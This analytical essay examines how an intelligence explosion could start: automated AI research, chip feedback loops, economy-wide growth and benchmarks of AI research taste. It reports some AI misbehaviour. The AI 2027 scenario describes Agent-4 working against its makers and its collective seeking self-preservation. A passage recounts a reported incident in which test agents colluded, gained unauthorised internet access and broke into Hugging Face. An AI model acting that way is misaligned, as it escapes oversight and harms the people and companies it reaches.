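Aschenbrenner's essay based its forecast on figures from the time, including the price of using GPT-4 Turbo and the few hundred researchers that, by his count, each leading developer had. He expected systems that could nearly replace an engineer in 2026 or 2027, then systems that could do more than 90% of a researcher's job, and finally full automation. He claimed a threefold speedup for the second stage, which is cautious because Amdahl's law would allow up to tenfold at 90% automation. He chose the lower figure partly because a giant organisation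 of AI researchers would take time to run smoothly. Once research was fully automated, he thought, a decade of algorithmic progress would fit into a year or less. AI systems now write most of the code at AI companies, which roughly fits his first stage but doesn't confirm the increase in pace he expected from it.

Aschenbrenner expected a million times more research effort to bring only ten times more progress, because the new researchers would have to share a limited supply of computing power for experiments. He argued that some human researchers already achieve ten times as much as others with the same chips, and that AI systems that had read every paper and checked every line of code could do at least as well. This comparison makes tenfold gains plausible for individual projects. It is weaker evidence for tenfold gains across a whole department, which may already have put its best people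 in charge of the experiments that use the most computing power.

Eth and Davidson say less about the stages and focus on the moment when AI can replace any remote worker in AI research and development. They guess that the doubling time for software efficiency would then fall from about six months to one or two months, but they offer this initial speed-up only as a ballpark figure. Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on the returns to research, *r*. On their account, an intelligence explosion could start without the enormous multipliers of *AI 2027*, because even a threefold gain at full automation could grow if the feedback loop were strong enough.

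*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives the most detailed sequence, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of models named Agent-1 to Agent-5. By January 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at engineering, but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist. Every researcher now manages a team of AIs. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but algorithmic progress is only four times faster than it would be without AI. By June, most of the staff can't usefully contribute. The best researchers still have some taste and planning ability that the models lack, but when they propose an idea, the AI often replies that it tested the idea thoroughly three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. By September, each copy of Agent-4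 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies are running at about 50 times human speed.

In this scenario, a multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The figure excludes gains from adding chips, which account for about half of current AI progress, so the multiplier of 4 in March only about doubles the overall pace. It is also relative to what people would have achieved at the same point. If researchers working without AI would have run into hard limits after ten years, a multiplier of 100 would bring AI to the same limits in about five weeks, and progress would stop there.

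Amdahl's law shows how much harder the later figures are to reach than the earlier ones. If coding took almost no time and everything else stayed the same, a fourfold gain would mean that coding had taken up three-quarters of the original time, which is high but imaginable. A fiftyfold gain means that all the remaining delays add up to 2% of the original time. The multiplier includes the time that experiments take, so Agent-4 must also learn in one week of experiments what would have taken people about a year, with only modest growth in the number of chips. The scenario does treat computing power for experiments as the main limit, since so much labour at such speed would otherwise achieve far more. But the jump from 4 to 50 in six months depends on the AI's judgement about experiments rather than its coding, and that is the part of the job with the least evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues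 say that events in 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster than they describe.

In all three accounts, people stop mattering as researchers, but they don't necessarily lose control of the company at the same time. In *AI 2027*, a committee of OpenBrain managers and government officials meets in October 2027, after evidence emerges that Agent-4 is working against its makers. Human researchers contribute almost nothing by then, but the committee can still stop the project. In one version of the story, the committee votes six to four to continue.

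### One system or a research organisation?

If a single model directs thousands of copies of itself, an automated research department becomes harder to distinguish from a self-improving machine. All the copies share the same weights, and one of them may set the tasks for the rest. *AI 2027* describes the copies of Agent-4 as a corporation within a corporation, but OpenBrain's staff soon talk about what "Agent-4" thinks or does as though it were one person.

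A group of AI copies doing research inside a developer counts as a research organisation because of how it makes progress. Its members divide up the work, run experiments on a limited supply of chips and share their results. Adding copies or chips speeds it up, and it fails in some of the same ways as human departments, such as when two teams unknowingly do the same work. It improves AI by training a successor, which may have a quite different design. A single copy of the same model would be an excellent researcher, but it would find improvements far more slowly. The explosion in *AI 2027* comes from an organisation by this standard, even though every member is the same program.

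The group looks more like a single system when judged by its aims. In the scenario, the copies of Agent-4 have hardly any internal factions. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, since that happens constantly during the work, but the collective tries to preserve itself and extend its influence. Every copy would share any flaw in the model's aims, whereas a dishonest employee in a human company usually has honest colleagues. Anyone worried about losing control of AI therefore has good reason to treat the collective as one agent.

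Separate AI agents can act together without being designed to, as a real incident in 2026 showed. Chan and colleagues recount that OpenAI gave cybersecurity tests to about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They cooperated by sending messages, as people in an organisation do. Agent-5, the last model in the *AI 2027* series, is closer to a single mind because its 400,000 copies share a memory.

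Something like Yudkowsky's seed AI also first appears in the story with Agent-5. The copies of Agent-4 work out how their own neural network functions and rewrite much of it as readable code, which produces Agent-5. But this happens in November 2027, almost two years after AI began to speed up OpenBrain's research, and it takes hundreds of thousands of superhuman researchers.

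## Better chips and more chip factories

An AI developer that had automated its own research could also use its AI workforce to improve chips and build more of them. This would let the developer train more capable models and run more copies of each, and those copies could then improve chips again. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides this process into the chip technology loop, in which AI raises the quality of chips, and the chip production loop, in which AI and robots raise their number. The first loop requires mostly cognitive work from the AI, while the second also requires machines that can dig, carry and build.

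### What AI would have to take over

To drive the chip technology loop by itself, AI would have to do all the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but printing enough of the new chips to equal the existing stock takes much longer, perhaps a year. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill infer the one-year estimate from Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which had been doubling about every 12 months.

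Suppose the world has 100 AI chips and makes 100 more over the next year. With the old design, it ends the year with 200 chips' worth of computing power. If the new chips are twice as fast, it ends with the equivalent of 300 old chips, which is only 50% more. After the first month, the gain is about 8%. A better training algorithm, by contrast, works on every chip at once, and a new model can benefit from it after a training run of about three months. A developer can shorten the wait for hardware, but not eliminate it, by reserving a larger share of the new chips for its biggest training runs.

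Changes to the manufacturing process take longer to reach finished chips than new designs do. If AI at ASML invents a better printing machine, somebody has to build it and install it in a factory before it can print chips. Discoveries in basic materials science can take even longer.

The chip production loop covers physical work, including mining and transporting raw materials and building and running factories. In the loop's purest form, robots do all of this work, and the chips they make train AI that designs better robots. A new factory takes years to build, though Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to find faster ways to build one. AI capable of this would have to come from a loop that was already running.

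### The chances of acceleration

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimated how likely AI progress is to keep accelerating once AI has fully automated each loop. They also estimated how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) each loop could add to effective compute before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration alone | Chance in combination with the loops above it | Room for improvement |
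|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | About 50% | – | 12 or 13 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months | About 65% | About 75% | About 6 |
| Chip production | Years | About 80% | About 90% | About 5 on Earth, and 9 more with all the sun's energy |

The software figure depends on estimates of the returns to research, *r*, which centre on 1.2 but range from 0.4 to 3.6. For chip technology, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has historically brought roughly five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys.

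This can be true even though Cunningham and colleagues report that progress in semiconductors does not sustain itself. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers makes improvements arrive twice as fast. Five doublings of quality per doubling of researchers then implies that, with a fixed number of human researchers, a 1% better chip makes further improvements arrive 0.8% faster. That is below the 1% needed for steady growth, so progress would slow down. But if AI does the research, chips that are 1% better can also run 1% more AI researchers. Their work adds another 1%, which brings the total to 1.8%, so progress would speed up.

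The weak point in this reasoning is that all research inputs together produced the five doublings, whereas AI would supply only the thinking. If thinking accounted for half the effect, five would fall to two and a half, and the loop would still accelerate. It would not accelerate if thinking accounted for less than a fifth, because the number would then be below one. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill judge that it probably stays above one, but they have not measured it.

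The historical record also comes from a period when research effort grew gradually. Epoch AI has argued that limits on how much research can proceed in parallel could delay an explosion, even where conventional models predict one from past growth rates. For example, a million new chip researchers would still have to wait for the factory to make a test chip.

The case for the chip production loop relies more on simple arithmetic. If robots can build everything that robots and chip factories require, twice as many robots can build twice as much. That alone produces growth at a steady rate, and any improvement that robots make to robot technology accelerates it. Scarce natural resources could slow growth by taking more and more work to extract, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. The argument is convincing once robots can do every job from mining to factory work, but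 it doesn't help predict when that will be.

If the software and chip technology loops had independent chances of 50% and 65% of accelerating, at least one would accelerate 82.5% of the time, even before counting cases where they accelerate only in combination. The combined estimate is lower, at 75%, which implies that the two loops share many risks. For example, if ideas run out faster than expected in software, the same may happen in chip design.

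None of the figures accounts for regulation or conflict, so the overall chances are lower. This affects hardware most, because a software loop could run inside one company's existing data centres, whereas the chip supply chain spans Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. A war or an export ban in any of these places could interrupt it.

### How far hardware could go

The estimates of room for improvement come from a companion piece, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which describes itself as a rough research note. For chip technology it measures how many calculations a chip can do with one joule of energy. The figure in early 2025 was about 10 trillion. Landauer's limit, a result in physics, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so that a joule pays for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.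 If each calculation erases about 10 bits, the ceiling is

3 × 10²⁰ ÷ 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule

or about three million times the 2025 figure. Only a factor of about 200 lies within the present type of chip. The remaining factor of 15,000 would require some other technology, about which the limit itself reveals nothing. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go further.

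Energy limits chip production. AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity when Forethought made its estimate, and Forethought supposes that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could multiply the energy available to the economy by about 3,000. Together, these would increase the energy available for AI chips by a factor of 300,000. Capturing all of the sun's output from space would add another factor of a billion, but surrounding the sun with solar panels has little bearing on how an explosion begins.

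Forethought estimates the software limit by comparison with the human brain. It estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ calculations and assumes that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, so AI would need to become five orders of magnitude more efficient to match human learning. It adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because brains evolved under biological constraints and most people spend little of their lives in focused study. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives 13 in its summary, but this tenfold difference is small compared with the millionfold width of the range.

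To translate these limits into capabilities, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill count each thousandfold increase in effective compute as one jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By this measure, software would provide about four more jumps, chip technology about two, and chip production between two and five. This conversion becomes less reliable if the relationship between compute and capability weakens.

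Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and each new fly contains a new brain, so biological computing machinery can be copied at that speed. However, a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs as a chip can, and machinery with that flexibility may take longer to make. The comparison makes it conceivable that hardware production could be very fast in the long run, but it has little bearing on the first factories, which people would still build at the ordinary pace.

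### Loops that accelerate only together

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses combinations of feedback loops mathematically. In its model, research and automation in one field make research in other fields more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the combined effects, including the extra research that higher output pays for, outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress can therefore accelerate across several fields together even if it would slow down in each field alone.

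A small example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose AI does the research on both software and chips, and improvements in each have these effects:

| Effect of a 1% improvement in | on the arrival of software improvements | on the arrival of chip improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.7% faster | 0.4% faster |
| Chips | 0.4% faster | 0.7% faster |

If only software improves, each 1% gain makes further gains arrive 0.7% faster. That is less than the 1% needed to keep the doubling time constant, so each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last. Chip progress alone would slow in the same way. But if both get 1% better, software improvements arrive 0.7% + 0.4% = 1.1% faster, and so do chip improvements. This 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the table, which measures the strength of the feedback in the whole system. Because it is above 1, progress in both technologies accelerates.

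The acceleration in this example is mild, with each doubling taking about 7% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take about seven and a half years, and only then would the pace have doubled. A pair of loops can thus meet the mathematical definition of an explosion long before it produces years of progress within months.

Help must also flow in both directions. For two technologies with the same effect on themselves, the combined figure is that effect plus the square root of the product of the two cross effects:

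0.7 + √(0.4 × 0.4) = 1.1

If software's effect on chips were 0.9 and chips' effect on software only 0.1, the result would be exactly 1. If chips had no effect on software, the result would stay at 0.7, however much software helped chips. Cunningham and colleagues find a similar rule within a single loop, where the strength of the whole is the product of its links, so one weak link can make the whole loop weak. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and each 1% gain in capability makes research 0.5% faster, the loop contributes only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

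The same logic can apply to companies instead of technologies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper that models self-amplifying research, shows that when developers share improvements, the field can sustain a loop of self-improvement even if no developer could do so alone. This gives mathematical support to Hanson's expectation that growth will be widely spread.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues automate all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. Within six years, the model reaches a singularity, where growth becomes mathematically infinite. Since so little of the other work is automated, the result does not require robot-built factories. It depends on the calibration and on effects that are not obvious from the condition alone, such as how fast AI takes over further tasks. With bottlenecks,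 the result holds only if automation advances quickly enough. The worked example above is even more favorable to an explosion, because it assumes that software gains help chips immediately, while real chips arrive months later.

### AI in chip design

AI already does some chip design, mostly in parts of the job where software can quickly score the result. When AI places components on a chip, for example, a program can calculate how far the signals have to travel. Tom's Hardware reports that AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system, has produced layouts for three generations of Google's own AI chips, and that DeepMind calls the layouts superhuman. This is a small working example of the chip technology loop. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, reports that its DSO.ai tool has helped send more than 100 designs to the factory, made customers more than three times as productive, and cut power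 use by up to 25%. These figures come from the companies that make the tools.

Academic results also support this. A system called VeoPlace looks at pictures of a chip layout and suggests better arrangements. *Rethinking Chip Design with AI That Can “See”* (John, 2026) reports that it reduced the total distance signals travel compared with several leading methods. Its developers meant it to support engineers rather than replace them.

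In 2026 AI agents began to produce whole chip designs. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent a 219-word description of a processor. Within 12 hours and without human help, it produced several versions of a complete layout, the file a factory needs to make the chip. The design was meant to run at 1.48 gigahertz and performed roughly like an Intel Celeron from 2011. Tom's Hardware points out that it was a simple processor with no cache, the fast memory that keeps data close to where it is used. By comparison, designing a leading chip costs over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months.

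The agent also used many tens of billions of tokens. To count automated researchers, Chan and colleagues treat 500,000 tokens as a day's research. At that rate, even 20 billion tokens would represent 40,000 working days. A simple processor takes human engineers far less time than that, so the conversion badly overstates what the agent achieved per token.

Others have since obtained similar results with fewer resources. Hsu, an unaffiliated researcher, used one workstation and a consumer AI subscription to take small processors from code to finished layout. The faster versions used a research model of a manufacturing process that no factory runs. Krishna and colleagues have come closer to a loop in which AI improves the hardware it runs on. Their agent took 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models, a result cited in *CHIA* (2026), a paper on AI-driven hardware design.

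People still set the targets and check much of the work. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) describes general coding agents that design analog circuits by writing programs, testing the output and trying again, tens to hundreds of times. Each attempt takes a few minutes to a few tens of minutes. Humans supply the specification, inspect layouts at agreed points and comment when necessary. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 353 tasks in the physical layout of chips. They did much better on the concepts than on carrying out the work with real design tools. That result is consistent with the successes, which came from systems built to run those tools repeatedly.

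OpenAI's first inference chip, Jalapeño, shows how engineers and AI currently divide the work in a commercial project. The company took the chip from concept to finished design in nine months. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman has said that engineers had already optimised the components and that AI searched for better ways to combine them. This saved weeks and a good deal of chip area, but he thought human designers could have found all the improvements.

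Faster design also doesn't shorten the time factories take to make the chips, so Amdahl's law applies here too. If a new generation takes 24 months to design and 12 months to print in large numbers, even instant design would make the cycle only three times faster. Further progress requires faster printing, better machines or more factories, and none of the chip-design results measures progress on those.

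### Could hardware come first?

Hardware is a poor candidate for the first step on most of the five tests. Software research is entirely virtual and will probably be automated first, whereas automating chip production requires capable robots. Even if AI took over software and chip research on the same day, progress would speed up in software first, because a developer could train about four new models, at three months each, before factories had produced as many improved chips as already existed. The physical steps in the chip loops also make them more vulnerable to delays from shortages, governments and construction schedules. Almost all the evidence so far of AI's contribution to hardware comes from chip design.

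The estimated probabilities of acceleration are higher for hardware than for software, though they rest on a few historical ratios and on robots that don't exist yet. Better chips also make new software improvements possible, because algorithms can exploit the new designs and researchers can run larger experiments. If the software loop began to fade after a few doublings, the AI researchers it had produced could still work on chips, and the two loops might then accelerate together. For some years at least, the pace of progress would then depend on how fast factories could make chips.

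## Growth across the whole economy

AI developers need money from customers or investors to pay for chips and chip factories. If better AI earns more, and developers spend the extra money on more chips and data, wide use of AI could accelerate progress even if no developer automates its own research. Two other accounts also begin with wide use. In one, copies of an AI system learn from the jobs they do and pool what they learn. In the other, intelligence grows out of interactions among huge numbers of people and AI agents.

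### Revenue that buys computing power

Cunningham and colleagues add this money loop to their model of AI research, where output can stand for either a country's GDP or one company's revenue. The loop already operates within companies, since a developer with a better model sells more and can afford more chips. One company can do this without much effect on the price of chips, but if every developer does it at once, they compete for the chips that factories can make.

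Acceleration now sustains itself if the three terms in the table add up to more than 1. C is capability, Y is output or revenue, A is algorithmic efficiency, and Ȧ is the rate at which A improves. T is training compute, D is data, E is experiment compute, and K is the compute that runs AI researchers. ε(Y,C) is the percentage rise in Y that follows a 1% rise in C, and likewise for other pairs of letters. The numbers in the last column are invented.

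| Channel | Term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms raise capability, which finds more algorithms | ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ,A)) | 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.60 |
| Output buys training compute and data | ε(Y,C) × (ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)) | 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.24 |
| Output buys compute for experiments and AI researchers | ε(C,A) × ε(Y,C) × (ε(Ȧ,E) + ε(Ȧ,K)) ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ,A)) | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 0.24 |

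The total is 1.08, so progress accelerates, although the software loop alone, at 0.60, would fade. The result depends on ε(Y,C), the response of revenue to capability. If a 1% gain in capability raised revenue by 0.2% instead of 0.3%, the total would be 0.92 and the acceleration would not sustain itself. The middle channel doesn't involve algorithms, so if it were strong enough, AI progress could accelerate just because a richer economy bought more chips and data.

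The condition assumes that 1% more output adds 1% to the flow of new compute and data. This seems generous for data, since money can't always buy more of the useful kind. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the full condition, which requires five more quantities than the condition for the software loop alone. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

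Spending on data centres is rising fast. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a paper that puts capital spending by the five largest cloud companies at roughly $380 billion in 2025, $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. The last two figures are estimates. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, according to Epoch AI data cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

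These figures do not yet amount to a self-sustaining loop, because AI developers fund most of their spending with investors' money rather than revenue. Investors may put in more when models improve, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring how much more. But a loop that depends on investors' expectations can stop when those expectations change. Effects on the wider economy are also small so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

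Growth accelerates only if its rate rises, however high the rate already is. Outside funding for AI can't keep growing at this pace for long. If the cloud companies' spending doubled every year from its 2026 level, it would pass a tenth of today's world output within about four years. Well before then, revenue from AI would have to cover the cost of its expansion.

### A model of the whole loop

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates the money loop for the world economy. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. Effective compute determines how many of the economy's tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. Digital workers, people and capital together produce output, and part of it is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximise the value of people's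 consumption over time.

In Epoch AI's simulations, investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when Epoch published the model. During automation, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and that growth above 30% a year requires automating closer to 50–70% of tasks.

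In *GATE*, the 70% of tasks still done by people limit growth less than Amdahl's law would imply, because the model assumes that cheap automated work can partly replace scarce human work. Amdahl's law allows no substitution between tasks, so if AI did 30% of tasks at no cost and the displaced workers moved to the rest, the workforce could deliver at most 1.43 times as much. With *GATE*'s default setting, the standard formula gives about 2.5 times. Spread over five years, that gain is 20% a year, provided that investment in buildings and machines keeps up. Very fast growth can therefore come from a one-time gain, without an accelerating feedback loop.

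The model's investment figures are hard to believe. Its planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho also call its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They added to the model investors who doubt that full automation is possible, developers who capture only part of the value of their research, and workers who can't change jobs. Growth still reached 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks. They take the gap between the model's AI spending and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they can't fully explain the gap.

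A likelier explanation is that the model makes automation too easy. *GATE* assumes that AI will eventually do every task if it has enough compute, and it leaves out shortages of data and the need for robots. But it also leaves out AI's effect on other technologies, and including that would make growth faster. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found that economists' forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth over the next decade ranged from 0.1% to 30%.

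*GATE* also can't help determine whether an explosion would begin in a laboratory or in the economy. Potlogea and Ho explain that, in the model, software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude within a year only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as 1,000% a year. The model therefore rules out an explosion that starts in software and leaves the economy largely unchanged.

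### Learning on the job

People get better at a job by doing it, but language models mostly don't, because developers freeze their weights before release. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, considers this the main obstacle to using AI as an employee. He compares it to teaching the saxophone to a line of students, where each student gets a single attempt and the next gets only written notes on what went wrong.

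If developers overcome this, Patel expects a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Copies of an AI would work throughout the economy, learn on the job and combine what they learned, so one AI would in effect practise every job at once. Ten thousand copies could gain more than 800 years of experience each month. As their skills improved, they would get more jobs and therefore more experience. Patel thinks such an AI might become superintelligent without any further progress in algorithms.

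Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he added a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, in which specialised agents send what they learn back to a central "hive mind" model that trains on it in batches. Patel expected AI's ability to learn on the job to improve gradually over five to ten years. He didn't expect the first developer to pull far ahead, because he thought rivals would soon copy each advance.

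The loop could weaken as it grows, since the millionth copy doing accounts handles much the same problems as the first thousand. If every tenfold increase in pooled experience brings the same gain in skill, going from a million copies to a billion would bring only three such gains. For progress to keep accelerating, lessons from one job would have to help with other jobs, or make the AI better at learning.

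Most AI in 2026 cannot do this. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that new training tends to overwrite what a network has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers work around it by letting models consult stored notes, or by adding small sets of trainable weights to a frozen model. Google's Nested Learning, which changes some weights quickly and others slowly, reduced forgetting in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial ones. Google did not test whether those models could learn new skills in real work.

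The nearest working example comes from Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers. One of its models suggests edits as people type, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions they accept, drawing on more than 400 million requests a day. The company also retrains its coding agent, Composer, on billions of tokens from users' sessions, and can produce a new version every five hours. Daily Dose of DS, a data-science publication, reports that in one comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Pooled learning from deployment therefore exists, but in a field where users' reactions provide a quick score. The reported gains are small, and they were measured on the same job that supplied the training data.

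Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a laboratory could start an intelligence explosion before growth accelerates across the whole economy. Automated researchers would discover a method for learning from few examples, so AI wouldn't need millions of records from every job. Patel finds it implausible that AI without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. His objection is not decisive, since engineers often build machines with abilities they lack themselves. But if good research requires learning on the job, the laboratory would need the new method before it could automate the researchers meant to discover it.

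### A society of agents

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that the next leap in intelligence will come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents, rather than from one enormous mind. They argue that earlier leaps came from new forms of social organisation, including larger primate groups, language, and later writing and law. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they served. They expect AI agents to copy themselves, divide up a problem and combine their answers.

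Experimental evidence that disagreement helps reasoning comes from models such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their written reasoning often resembles an argument among several people, and experiments that amplified this pattern linked it to the models' higher accuracy on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made the pattern more common. But the arguments took place inside individual models, so a single laboratory could exploit the effect as easily as a whole economy could.

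In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that a broad range of specialised AI services could together provide superintelligent abilities, without a single agent that pursued its own goals. Automated research and development would keep improving the services. This is compatible with an intelligence explosion starting inside AI developers, because the feedback still runs through research.

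The account by Evans and colleagues is less clear about what would accelerate. They deny that intelligence is a single quantity, and they name no other measure or rate. They also say that the explosion has already begun, which is true only if "explosion" no longer implies years of progress in months. Researchers could test a narrower claim, that larger or better-organised groups of agents solve harder problems, by giving each group the same total computing power. A feedback loop would also require the groups to discover better ways of organising themselves, and to get faster at it.

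### The five tests

Both the money loop and learning on the job require AI to automate ordinary work first, such as accounting or customer service. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI will take over much of this work before it can fully replace researchers.

Generation times differ widely. A cycle that depends on money can easily take more than a year, because a developer has to earn or raise the money, buy chips, find or build a data centre and train a model. Cursor's cycle takes five hours, compared with about three months for a frontier training run, but each Cursor cycle seems to achieve little. The collective account has no defined cycle.

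Nobody has measured the strength of any of these loops, whereas rough estimates of *r* exist for the software loop. Local resistance can also slow the money loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because residents opposed them. Learning on the job could stall if employers refused to let an AI carry their trade secrets to competitors. Import AI, a newsletter, describes a start-up called Noeri that has raised $110 million to build many specialised models, each drawing on one organisation's data. If that approach prevailed, what an AI learned at one organisation would not spread to others.

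### The first year from outside

A laboratory-led start might hardly appear in economic statistics. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output elsewhere. A software loop needs only the narrow ones. In its first year, outsiders might see a rush of results in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, while most workplaces changed little. The developer might also keep more of its chips for research, leaving fewer for customers.

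An economy-wide start would be much more visible. Epoch AI expects waves of automation to disrupt many occupations before growth becomes explosive. Productivity would rise across many industries, and customers' payments would cover a growing share of the cost of new data centres. AI itself might improve no faster than before. Even at 20% growth a year, an economy takes nearly four years to double, so growth in the first year would probably be too slow to count as an intelligence explosion under the definition based on pace.

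Record revenue and chip spending could accompany an intelligence explosion that begins either inside AI developers or across the whole economy, because a developer that automates its own programming can sell the same tools to everyone else. But if AI capabilities start to improve much faster than growth in computing power can explain, while most other industries look unchanged, the acceleration is probably coming from inside the developers.

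## Why AI research might be automated before other work

An intelligence explosion can begin inside an AI developer only if AI automates much of AI research before it automates chip-making or enough ordinary work to speed up the whole economy. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and colleagues think this order is likely because AI research is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and gives a competitive edge to whoever automates it. AI companies also have unmatched data on, and expertise in, their own workflows. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add that developers can put better software to use sooner than better chips. Some of these reasons give developers more incentive to automate AI research but don't make it easier to automate.

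### Digital work with a score

AI researchers run their experiments on computers, so an AI system would not need a robot body to replace them. This is a reason to expect AI research to be automated before nursing or chip production, but not before translation, bookkeeping, or other office work that can also be done on a computer.

AI research might also be automated early because much of it can be scored automatically. Recent progress in mathematics and programming came largely from models that made many attempts at a problem and learned from the ones that succeeded. That method needs a cheap and reliable way to recognise success, such as a program that checks proofs or runs tests. In much of AI research, an agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether the model learns faster. Chan and colleagues note that feedback in biology may be slower, noisier or more expensive.

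But scores cover only part of the job. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), an essay on how AI companies automate themselves, points out that evidence about whether an idea was good is sparse and arrives long after the idea. If a team tries one new way of building a model at a time, and each training run takes three months, it learns from at most four such decisions a year, whereas a coding model can have thousands of programs tested in a day.

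Scores can also mislead. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions to SWE-bench programming problems that automatic graders accept. The gap between passing an automatic test and being good enough to use is probably wider for research ideas than for programs.

### How good is AI's research taste?

Three benchmarks from late 2026 measure different parts of research taste, and AI does much better on some parts than on others.

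*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight AI research problems. Participants designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code so that programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one AI chip for 40 hours. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert.

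Every problem came with a fast, clear score, and nobody had to decide which problem was worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. An AI system they used to check 540 of the models' submissions found no ideas without precedent in the literature. It found none in the experts' submissions either, so the problems may not have required any.

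*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) required models to choose the research questions themselves. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed follow-up experiments and ranked them by promise. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models were much worse at choosing among their proposals than at producing them. Their first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but there was no evidence that ranking worked better than running the first experiment each model wrote down. The sample is small and the judges were AI models, but the weakness would matter to a developer that could run only one proposal in five.

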